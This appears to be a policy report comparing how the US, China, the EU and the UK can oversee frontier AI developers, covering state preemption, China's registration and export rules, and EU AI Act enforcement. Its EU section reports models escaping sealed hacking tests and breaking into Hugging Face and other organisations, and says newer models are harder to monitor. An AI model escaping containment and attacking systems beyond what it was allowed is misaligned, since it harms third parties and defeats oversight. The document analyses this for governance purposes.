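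The administration then tried to do something similar without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law. EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute. A court would have to find that the state law conflicts with a federal statute or the constitution, and hardly any federal statutes deal with frontier AI.

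Federal pressure can weaken or stop state AI laws even where a legal challenge might fail. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill with thresholds much like California's. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, and the majority leader were both Republicans.

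In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft bill that would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft and is narrower, but its ban has no expiry date. States could not adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on developers about risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The sponsors very likely intend the ban to cover existing laws, since Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets, but "new" could also mean only laws passed after the bill.

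The ban also has no starting date of its own, so it would seem to apply as soon as the bill became law. Developers would then have a year to publish a federal safety framework, and the department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. For several months, states might therefore be unable to enforce duties that no federal rule had yet replaced.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. Lieu is also drafting a bill with a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the industry's case against differing state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and it estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most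 of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Most of the 131 laws have nothing to do with frontier safety. The few frontier safety laws have similar thresholds and duties, and a developer with billions in revenue can afford to comply with all of them.

Fiefia makes a better argument for some federal control, which is that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A state can't classify intelligence or test a model against military secrets. But he also opposes a long freeze on state laws, and told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal minimum that states could exceed would meet his concern, though officials or judges would have to decide which state laws count as more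 protective. For now, SB 53 remains enforceable, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January.

### Training and internal use

No federal law requires developers to tell the government that they have started training a frontier model, or to test the model before their own staff use it. Developers also don't have to show their models to federal agencies, although many have agreed to, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. A developer that keeps a model to itself may never reach the point at which the June executive order invites it to take part.

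California goes further by requiring a large developer's framework to explain how the company assesses a model before using it extensively internally. The risk summaries give state officials some idea of what the developer found, but the developer makes these assessments itself. SB 53 doesn't let inspectors examine an unreleased model, and state officials can't order a company to pause a training run.

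Developers may not have to report even a serious internal accident. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model as an incident only if someone is killed or injured. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that show a greatly increased risk of catastrophe, but that would be hard to prove. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it. The FRONTIER Act would not require an injury. Under that bill, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the attack, starting when it had good reason to believe it had lost control of its models. That was about a week after the attack.

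## What powers does China hold over its developers?

Chinese developers need official approval before offering a chatbot to the public in China, while American developers need no such approval at home. The approval mainly concerns what the chatbot says. China's most detailed proposal on exporting advanced models and dangerous AI tools dates from October 2026, and it was still a draft in early December.

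### How a public service gets registered

The basic rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies in July 2023. They cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. Officials interpret that phrase to include almost any chatbot.

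The Measures say little about procedure, but provincial offices of the CAC have published guidance. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer tests its own model and training data against a national standard.
2. It applies to the provincial office, with its test results, its list of blocked keywords, an account of its training data and a way for officials to try the model.
3. The provincial office runs its own tests, may ask for changes, and passes the application to the CAC's headquarters for a decision.
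4. If the CAC approves, it publishes the service's name and registration number, and the company has to display them.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

The tests come from a technical document of February 2024, which a national standard with similar tests replaced in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, from undermining the socialist system to discrimination and breach of copyright. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering them, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. The second set includes questions about Chinese politics and history, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every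 question on those subjects.

Officials can send back an application to register a service or leave it pending. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first attempt for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. Even so, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 346 services by March 2025. After a service launches, the agency can inspect the provider, demand explanations of its training data and algorithms, and order it to suspend the service.

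Article 2 of the Measures excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This leaves out internal use, however capable the model, and services only for foreigners. It also leaves out most business use, unless the business customer offers the model to the public. Published weights are harder to classify, because the Measures regulate services and a file on a foreign website isn't obviously a service to the Chinese public. A developer that publishes weights and also runs a chatbot in China has to register the chatbot.

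The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that these rules do less to protect the public than to signal support for the industry. She thinks this leniency may help Chinese companies in the short term but leave regulators unprepared for an accident. Her reading fits the exemptions well, but it fits the content tests less well because they place a real burden on anyone who wants Chinese users.

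### Rules on dangerous capabilities

A model can pass the content tests without anyone measuring how well it hacks. Some of the 31 risks, such as promoting terrorism, overlap with safety concerns. But the questions test what a chatbot will say, and a frontier safety test must also measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

China's guidance on the risks of advanced AI is mostly voluntary. The national cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, that people could lose control of advanced systems, and that flaws in an open model can pass to everything built on it. It doesn't require developers to run particular tests or hold back a model that fails one. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026,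 calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but doesn't impose either requirement.

The most specific Chinese document is a framework published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI, neither of which is a regulator. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. It resembles the safety policies of American developers and, like them, is voluntary.

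China may yet issue binding rules for developers. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in early November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. For now, the clearest official thresholds for dangerous AI are in a draft about exports.

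### The talks of July 2026

Many Chinese developers publish their weights to gain market share and hope to then sell cloud and support services, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials began to ask whether the best models should leave the country.

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a month of meetings that the Ministry of Commerce led with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. People familiar with the talks said participants discussed limiting overseas access to both closed and open models, perhaps only future ones. One source said officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West's access* (2026) says the Financial Times reported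 two weeks later that the ministry had asked the three companies whether and how to limit foreign downloads of model weights and transfers of training data abroad.

The Reuters report also mentions a tiered review of open models, in which basic tools would need a simple filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive would be kept in China or left unpublished. The idea came from a roundtable of legal experts in May, summarised in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Nobody has shown that the ministries adopted it.

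Officials had reasons to hesitate. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, pointed out that cutting off foreign users could ruin Chinese companies' competitiveness, but that an open-weight model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos could be used against China itself. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment similarly said in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* that Beijing would have to accept that "some models will eventually become dangerous".

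### The October draft

The ministry responded on 16 October with Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, a list that China has kept since 2001. China had already added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

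Companies could not export six of the 23 technologies and would need a licence to export the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The bans would cover AI that writes malicious code and evades detection well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that help find software flaws would need a licence if they meet certain benchmarks.

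For large models, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the licence requirement would cover the weights, source code, architecture and training methods of any model that meets one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by 20 October, and the largest were at about a fifth of it.
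- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Four Chinese models did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
- It is among the world's top ten on public rankings of things like performance, safety or use.

The second condition matters most at present. Chinese developers are short of compute and often build "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of a large network for each task. Such a model can have trillions of parameters without needing a correspondingly large amount of compute to train. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so more models will meet this condition. The third condition is vague enough to cover a popular but mediocre model, because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

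Another test concerns training data. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data" and require a licence for many trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define as information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that these rules could apply even if the data never leaves China. A developer could avoid this test if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the company met several other conditions.

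### What would happen to open weights?

The draft restricts open models much less than the July reports suggested. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and publishing a restricted model's weights would qualify for an "automatic" licence. According to the ministry's published answers, reprinted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, companies could generally export as soon as they reported. People abroad could also keep using restricted models through apps and websites, since the weights would stay where they were.

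Beijing's export draft focuses on transfers of the technology and does not restrict access to hosted models. This is almost the reverse of the American order of June, which cut foreigners off from a hosted model. The table shows how the registration rules and the export draft would apply to the main cases, assuming the model is on the restricted list and not the prohibited one.

| How people use the model | CAC registration | October export draft |
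|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff use it in China | No | No licence |
| The public in China uses a chatbot | Yes | No licence |
| Foreign customers use it online | No | No licence |
| A foreign customer runs the weights on its own servers | No | Licence |
| The developer runs the weights on its own cloud abroad | No | Possible automatic licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Unclear, unless it also offers a service in China | Automatic licence for a new release; exempt once public |

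Even with an automatic licence, the developer would have to report before publishing, while the ministry could still object. If officials became alarmed about a model, they could stop granting such licences automatically or move the technology to the prohibited list. It is uncertain how easily they could do this, because the ministry has not released all the details of these arrangements, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

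### What Beijing had decided by December

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October, unlike the rest of it. Companies must now register with the ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. The requirement applies to selling the technology abroad, licensing it to foreigners, and any change that gives a foreigner control of it. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing is collecting information before it decides what to license. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, possibly to capture open releases.

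On 22 October, a state media account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered, then published models and licensed them abroad. MiniMax said its registration covered some recent and upcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Both companies completed registration in under a week, which leaves little time for a serious test of what a model can do. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) says the form asks about the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, purpose and value, which would not show an official whether a model could help make a weapon.

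Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December, and no final version is publicly known. So Beijing had required developers to report certain exports but had not banned foreign downloads of the most advanced weights. Lobbying may have contributed to this outcome. According to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, two lawyers quoted in the state media account said the published text reflected several concerns companies had raised about an earlier version.

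Developers have changed what they release even though the ban is only a proposal. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The ban probably contributed to these changes, but it can't be the only cause. Zhipu carried out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft ban appeared, and Alibaba may earn more from a model that customers have to rent.

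### Other ways to press a company

Beijing also controls what its developers may send abroad, whom they may sell to and where their staff may travel. Chinese data laws require a company to get a CAC security assessment before it exports important data or, in most cases, the personal information of more than a million people in a year. This can make it harder to train on Chinese users' data in a foreign data centre. The Straits Times has reported that China expanded travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies, which keeps their knowledge in the country and the staff within officials' reach.

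In April 2026, China's state planner ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. New rules in June tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. At the July talks, officials also discussed restricting who may fund AI start-ups, according to one of Reuters' sources.

The state also has people inside some companies. Communist Party members can form a branch in a private company, and the company must support its activities. A state-backed investor has held 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021 and has the right to appoint one of its three directors. Branch members and directors could tell officials about models that only staff use. How often officials get information this way is unknown, and a director who approves the company's content policy may know very little about its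 training runs.

The Chinese government can also put pressure on developers through its support for computing. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips. Some provinces also offered cheaper electricity to sites that did so. The government could withhold this support from a careless developer, but the known conditions for receiving it promote Chinese chips and do not require safety tests.

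### Where these powers run out

Washington can also slow training by Chinese developers. Its limits on renting chips have threatened to slow Zhipu and Moonshot, and Huawei can't yet replace the lost computing power. Beijing has therefore had to weigh any new burden on its developers against the pressure they already face from abroad.

Training abroad might also leave a gap in the export draft. The ministry says the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. If Moonshot trained a model in Malaysia and kept the weights outside China, it could argue that no restricted technology had left the country. Officials might answer that the design and code had come from Beijing, where most of Moonshot's engineers work. They could also ignore the argument and summon the company's managers.

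China's pressure on developers has no effect on weights that are already public. Lawfare reported in July that Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on the 27th, while the ministry was still consulting other companies about restricting downloads. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

### Can Beijing stop a release faster than Washington?

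The best evidence that Beijing can make AI developers comply comes from outside AI. The Chinese ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021 against the wishes of Chinese regulators. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced an investigation on 2 July and ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app on 4 July. Didi did not fight the order in court. Chinese companies seldom do, and an AI developer that needs registrations, licences and electricity from the same government has even less reason to try. The response to the October draft also suggests that Beijing can change developers' behaviour before a ban becomes law.

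China could hardly act faster than the American government did in June, when Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving the commerce secretary's letter. Beijing is not publicly known to have stopped a frontier model because of its dangerous abilities. That is weak evidence, since a phone call from an official might leave no public trace, but the known record suggests caution. The ministry spent months consulting companies, then proposed automatic licences for open releases.

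There is little reason to think Beijing would take a hosted model offline faster than Washington would. It would probably find it easier to keep the model offline, because it faces no real equivalent of the lawsuit and congressional questions that followed the June order. Beijing's advantage is clearer for open weights. Chinese developers now have to register many exports in advance, whereas the American framework for early access excludes open-weight models. But this early warning helps only if officials know what the model can do, and the registration form doesn't require developers to tell them.

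## What can the European Union require of models built elsewhere?

The European Union has little of the world's AI compute, and its best-known developer, France's Mistral, is much smaller than the leading American developers. The EU's power over frontier models comes mainly from its roughly 450 million potential users. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers must follow EU rules if they want to supply models to the EU market. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules against developers since 2 August 2026, and by December it was reportedly preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic over models that escaped during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests.

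### How the Act reaches a foreign developer

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Selling access over the internet counts, and so does offering the weights for download. A Californian developer with no office or server in Europe therefore comes under the Act when its first French customer gets access. An early release to selected partners seems to count too if one of them is in the EU.

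A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers officials' questions. If it thinks the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Commission why. Developers of free, open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act's fines for model developers fall on the developer, not the representative.

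All developers covered by these rules must document their models, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, although open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation. The Act adds duties for models with systemic risk. It presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their compute in advance, so this notice can be due before training ends.

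Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. This range is much broader than that of the American framework for early access, which covers only hacking. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, as Punto Informatico notes.

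### What the Commission can do, and what it can do alone

The duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order changes and impose fines a year later (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). The Commission's AI Office does most of this work and prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues" (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

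If talks fail, the office can send a formal request for information under Article 91. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand access, including to source code, the most significant part of Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.

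A developer can be fined for breaking its duties, ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model or disobeying an order. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7 per cent maximum mentioned in some press reports applies to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring.

| Power | If the developer refuses and its home state won't help |
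|---|---|
| Request for information | The Commission can fine the developer but can't seize records in California |
| Evaluation | It can test the version on sale in Europe, but not an internal version or one without safeguards |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | It can fine the developer, and may get European businesses to stop offering the model; it can't delete downloaded weights |
| Fine | It can collect from assets in the EU, through member states' courts |

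The Commission can collect a fine without help from other governments, up to the value of what the developer has in Europe. To collect more from an American developer, it would need American courts, which traditionally refuse to collect another government's fines. OpenAI and Anthropic both have subsidiaries in Dublin, and they would have to abandon their European business to keep future income there out of the Commission's reach. The Commission's other powers are effective mostly because it can fine developers that don't comply.

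Inspections are similarly limited. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a power to inspect premises and interview people. The power covers products that developers build on their own models, such as chatbots. Officials could use it in Dublin but would need American consent to use it in San Francisco.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Either number is small for supervising several companies that each spend billions of dollars a year on AI.

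### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of these powers came from an event in July 2026, weeks before they took effect. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, took part in the attack. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model.

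Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a configuration error at Irregular, a company that ran the tests, gave Claude access to the real internet. The OpenAI attack affected Hugging Face customers in the EU. It is less clear whether any of the three organisations Claude broke into were European, and the Commission has asked about this.

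### Enforcement from August to December 2026

Press accounts give different dates for some of the Commission's steps. The most likely order is this:

- 31 July: Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.
- 2 August: the Commission's enforcement powers began.
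- By 26 August: the AI Office sent its first formal requests. One set, to developers of the most advanced models, covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.
- 9 October: the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on whether people can still monitor new models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.
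- 14 October: Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 6 November: the AI Office sent both companies specific questions about the incidents.
- 24 November: the Commission had both companies' replies.
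- 4 December: Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly January.

Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, a Saturday, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had reported them three days earlier. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission approached both companies about the incidents in October. But Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, points out that Virkkunen named no companies in Dublin, and the topics she listed match those of the August requests. In November, she told journalists in Lisbon that questions about the incidents had gone out "last Friday", according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The public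 therefore probably learned of the August requests in October, although the Commission may also have made an informal approach then.

In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that her officials still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The duty to report also depends on developers noticing incidents, and Virkkunen said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

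By early December, the Commission had not announced a finding or a fine against either company. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act apply to a model still in testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development "prior to" a model being placed on the market or put into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

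An anonymous Commission official took a different view, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. The EU based its rules for models on supply, although international law would have allowed it to base them on effects in Europe. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face. Article 2 covers some foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but according to a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), this is for output that the operator intended for use there. On the wording, Scannell has the better argument about a model that no one in Europe has ever been able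 to use.

The Commission could also argue that Anthropic's tests fall outside the exclusion, because the same paragraph says it does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The tests did take place on the real internet, but by mistake, and the Act's definition of such testing seems to describe planned trials. A court might not accept that a company can conduct such testing by accident.

A stronger argument comes from Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may come from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The mention of development would mean little if the law took no account of anything before release. The two articles are consistent if a developer, once it places a model on the market, becomes answerable for how it handled risks during development. Bloomberg's sources appear to read the law in a similar way, since they say the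 incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

On that reading, the Commission's power to act depends on which model did what. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 to selected users on 26 June. If any of those users were in the EU, OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the market when the attack happened, and Article 2(8) would not exclude later tests of it. The other model is much harder for the Commission to reach, because OpenAI never released it. For Anthropic, the answer likewise depends on which of the Claude models were already on sale in Europe.

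Both companies also have a defence based on timing. Their duties already applied in July, but the Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August, and EU law generally forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The Commission could avoid this problem by focusing on what the companies have done since then, including whether their risk assessments now deal with escapes and whether they answered its questions fully.

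If the Commission fines either company, the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which could take years. Until the courts rule, the Commission probably has a reasonable case against developers over models they also sell in Europe and a weak one over models they never release.

### Internal use

The Act is also unclear about models that staff use for real work before release. Recital 97 states that the duties for models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the statement about systemic risk may not be enough to cover a model that the developer never supplies to anyone.

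If an unreleased model in San Francisco checks requests to a chatbot that Europeans use, it is arguably essential to a service, and the Commission would have a fair claim that the duties apply. If the model only sorts the developer's own expense claims, the recital suggests that they do not, at least for a model without systemic risk. The most important case, a model that writes code for its successor, is uncertain. The developer could call this research, while the Commission could argue that the successor is a product the company could not have built without the model.

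Whether the Act applies may also depend on where a developer's staff work, because the Act's definition of putting an AI system into service includes a company's own use of it in the EU. An internal tool could therefore come under the Act if engineers in Dublin use it, but not if only engineers in San Francisco do. A developer could avoid this by keeping unreleased models away from its staff in the EU, and officials would struggle to notice if those staff used them anyway.

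### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide because that is easier than running two versions of their business. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Her 2020 book lists five conditions for it: a large market, officials able to enforce the rules, strict standards, a target that can't easily move away, and a product or production process that the company can't cheaply divide between markets. Consumers meet the fourth condition because few Europeans will move abroad to avoid a regulation, whereas investors can move their money.

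The EU clearly meets the first and fourth conditions for hosted models. Its rules are strict by international standards, though many let developers decide how to reduce a risk. Its weakest point is its capacity to enforce them, because the AI Office is small.

Siegmann and Anderljung examined the last condition in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They expected at least parts of the planned Act to change what companies did outside Europe. They also pointed out that separate versions of a product cost more to make when they have to differ from an early stage of development. A company that can add a European feature at the end has little reason to include it in products sold elsewhere.

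By this test, a hosted model is partly divisible. Training a second frontier model for Europe would be prohibitively expensive, so any EU duty that changes training changes the model for users everywhere. Requirements to protect the weights from theft also have effects outside Europe, as do safety testing requirements to a large extent. A developer that has tested a model for biological risks to satisfy the Commission has no reason to ignore the results elsewhere.

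Safeguards applied after training are easier to vary by region. A developer can apply different filters to European accounts, switch off a feature in Europe, or release the model later there than elsewhere. Regional differences are harder to maintain with open weights, because everyone downloads the same file and a licence that excludes Europeans is difficult to enforce.

There is some evidence of a Brussels effect in AI, but the effect is hard to separate from other causes. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code and briefed the Commission on the July incidents before they were public. But both companies had safety policies before the code existed, and California now requires them to publish one. The Commission's investigation could provide clearer evidence if it leads either company to change how it contains models under test, because the company would probably apply the change to all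 its tests.

### Withholding models, and pressure from Washington

A developer can avoid most of its EU duties for a new model by not offering it in the EU. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the money at stake. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, including $10 billion from the EU. The largest possible fine for one breach would be $1.5 billion, so leaving the EU for good would cost far more in lost sales than the fine. Delaying one new model by three months would cost much less than the $2.5 billion it earns there in that time, because EU customers would keep paying for its older models.

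A threat to delay a release in Europe is therefore more credible than a threat to leave. Delays could also do more harm than they did with earlier consumer products, because European banks and public bodies want the newest models to find flaws in their own software, as the long wait for Mythos showed. The Commission has to consider this before it asks a developer to withdraw a model. A withdrawal order would also harm European businesses that have built products on the model.

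The American government adds to the pressure. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg's report suggests that formal cases could increase the tension. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abusing its position in online advertising, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. In December 2025, the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under a different law, and later that month the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law.

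The Commission imposed both fines despite the risk of retaliation, so American pressure doesn't prevent enforcement. But it may make the Commission more cautious about the size and timing of penalties. The EU could threaten to restrict exports of ASML's chipmaking machines in return, but that would hurt a European company and would need the Dutch government's support.

Some campaigners want the Commission to be tougher. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, two other groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories ask the Commission to use every step the Act allows, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results, since the most demanding duties depend largely on developers' own reports.

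A negotiated outcome seems more likely than a recall. Under Article 93, a developer can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. OpenAI could, for example, promise to isolate its models more strictly during testing. The Commission could then fine OpenAI if it broke that promise, even though the tests would take place in the United States, where EU inspectors can't watch them.

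## What can the United Kingdom and other countries do?

A developer that left the EU would lose about 450 million potential users, compared with about 69 million in Britain, 52 million in South Korea and 28 million in Australia. Little frontier training takes place in these three countries either, so their governments need other ways to influence developers. Britain has a frontier developer's head office and skilled government testers, and South Korea has a new AI law that covers foreign companies. Australia has had to deal with a break-in by an American model that nobody in the country could use yet.

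### Google DeepMind in London

Many of Google DeepMind's senior researchers work in London. Parliament could let officials question them, demand test results and order managers to stop a training run, even if the computers were in Oklahoma. But if DeepMind's American parent wanted to continue, its engineers in California could probably take over the run, and British officials could do little more than fine the London company. Britain therefore has a better chance of learning early about a dangerous DeepMind model than of stopping it.

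Parliament has not yet created these powers. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article by a Labour MP, quotes the party's election promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By early December 2026, the government had not introduced a bill to do this. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that in November a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to examine a model or halt unsafe development. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and delay or ban a release.

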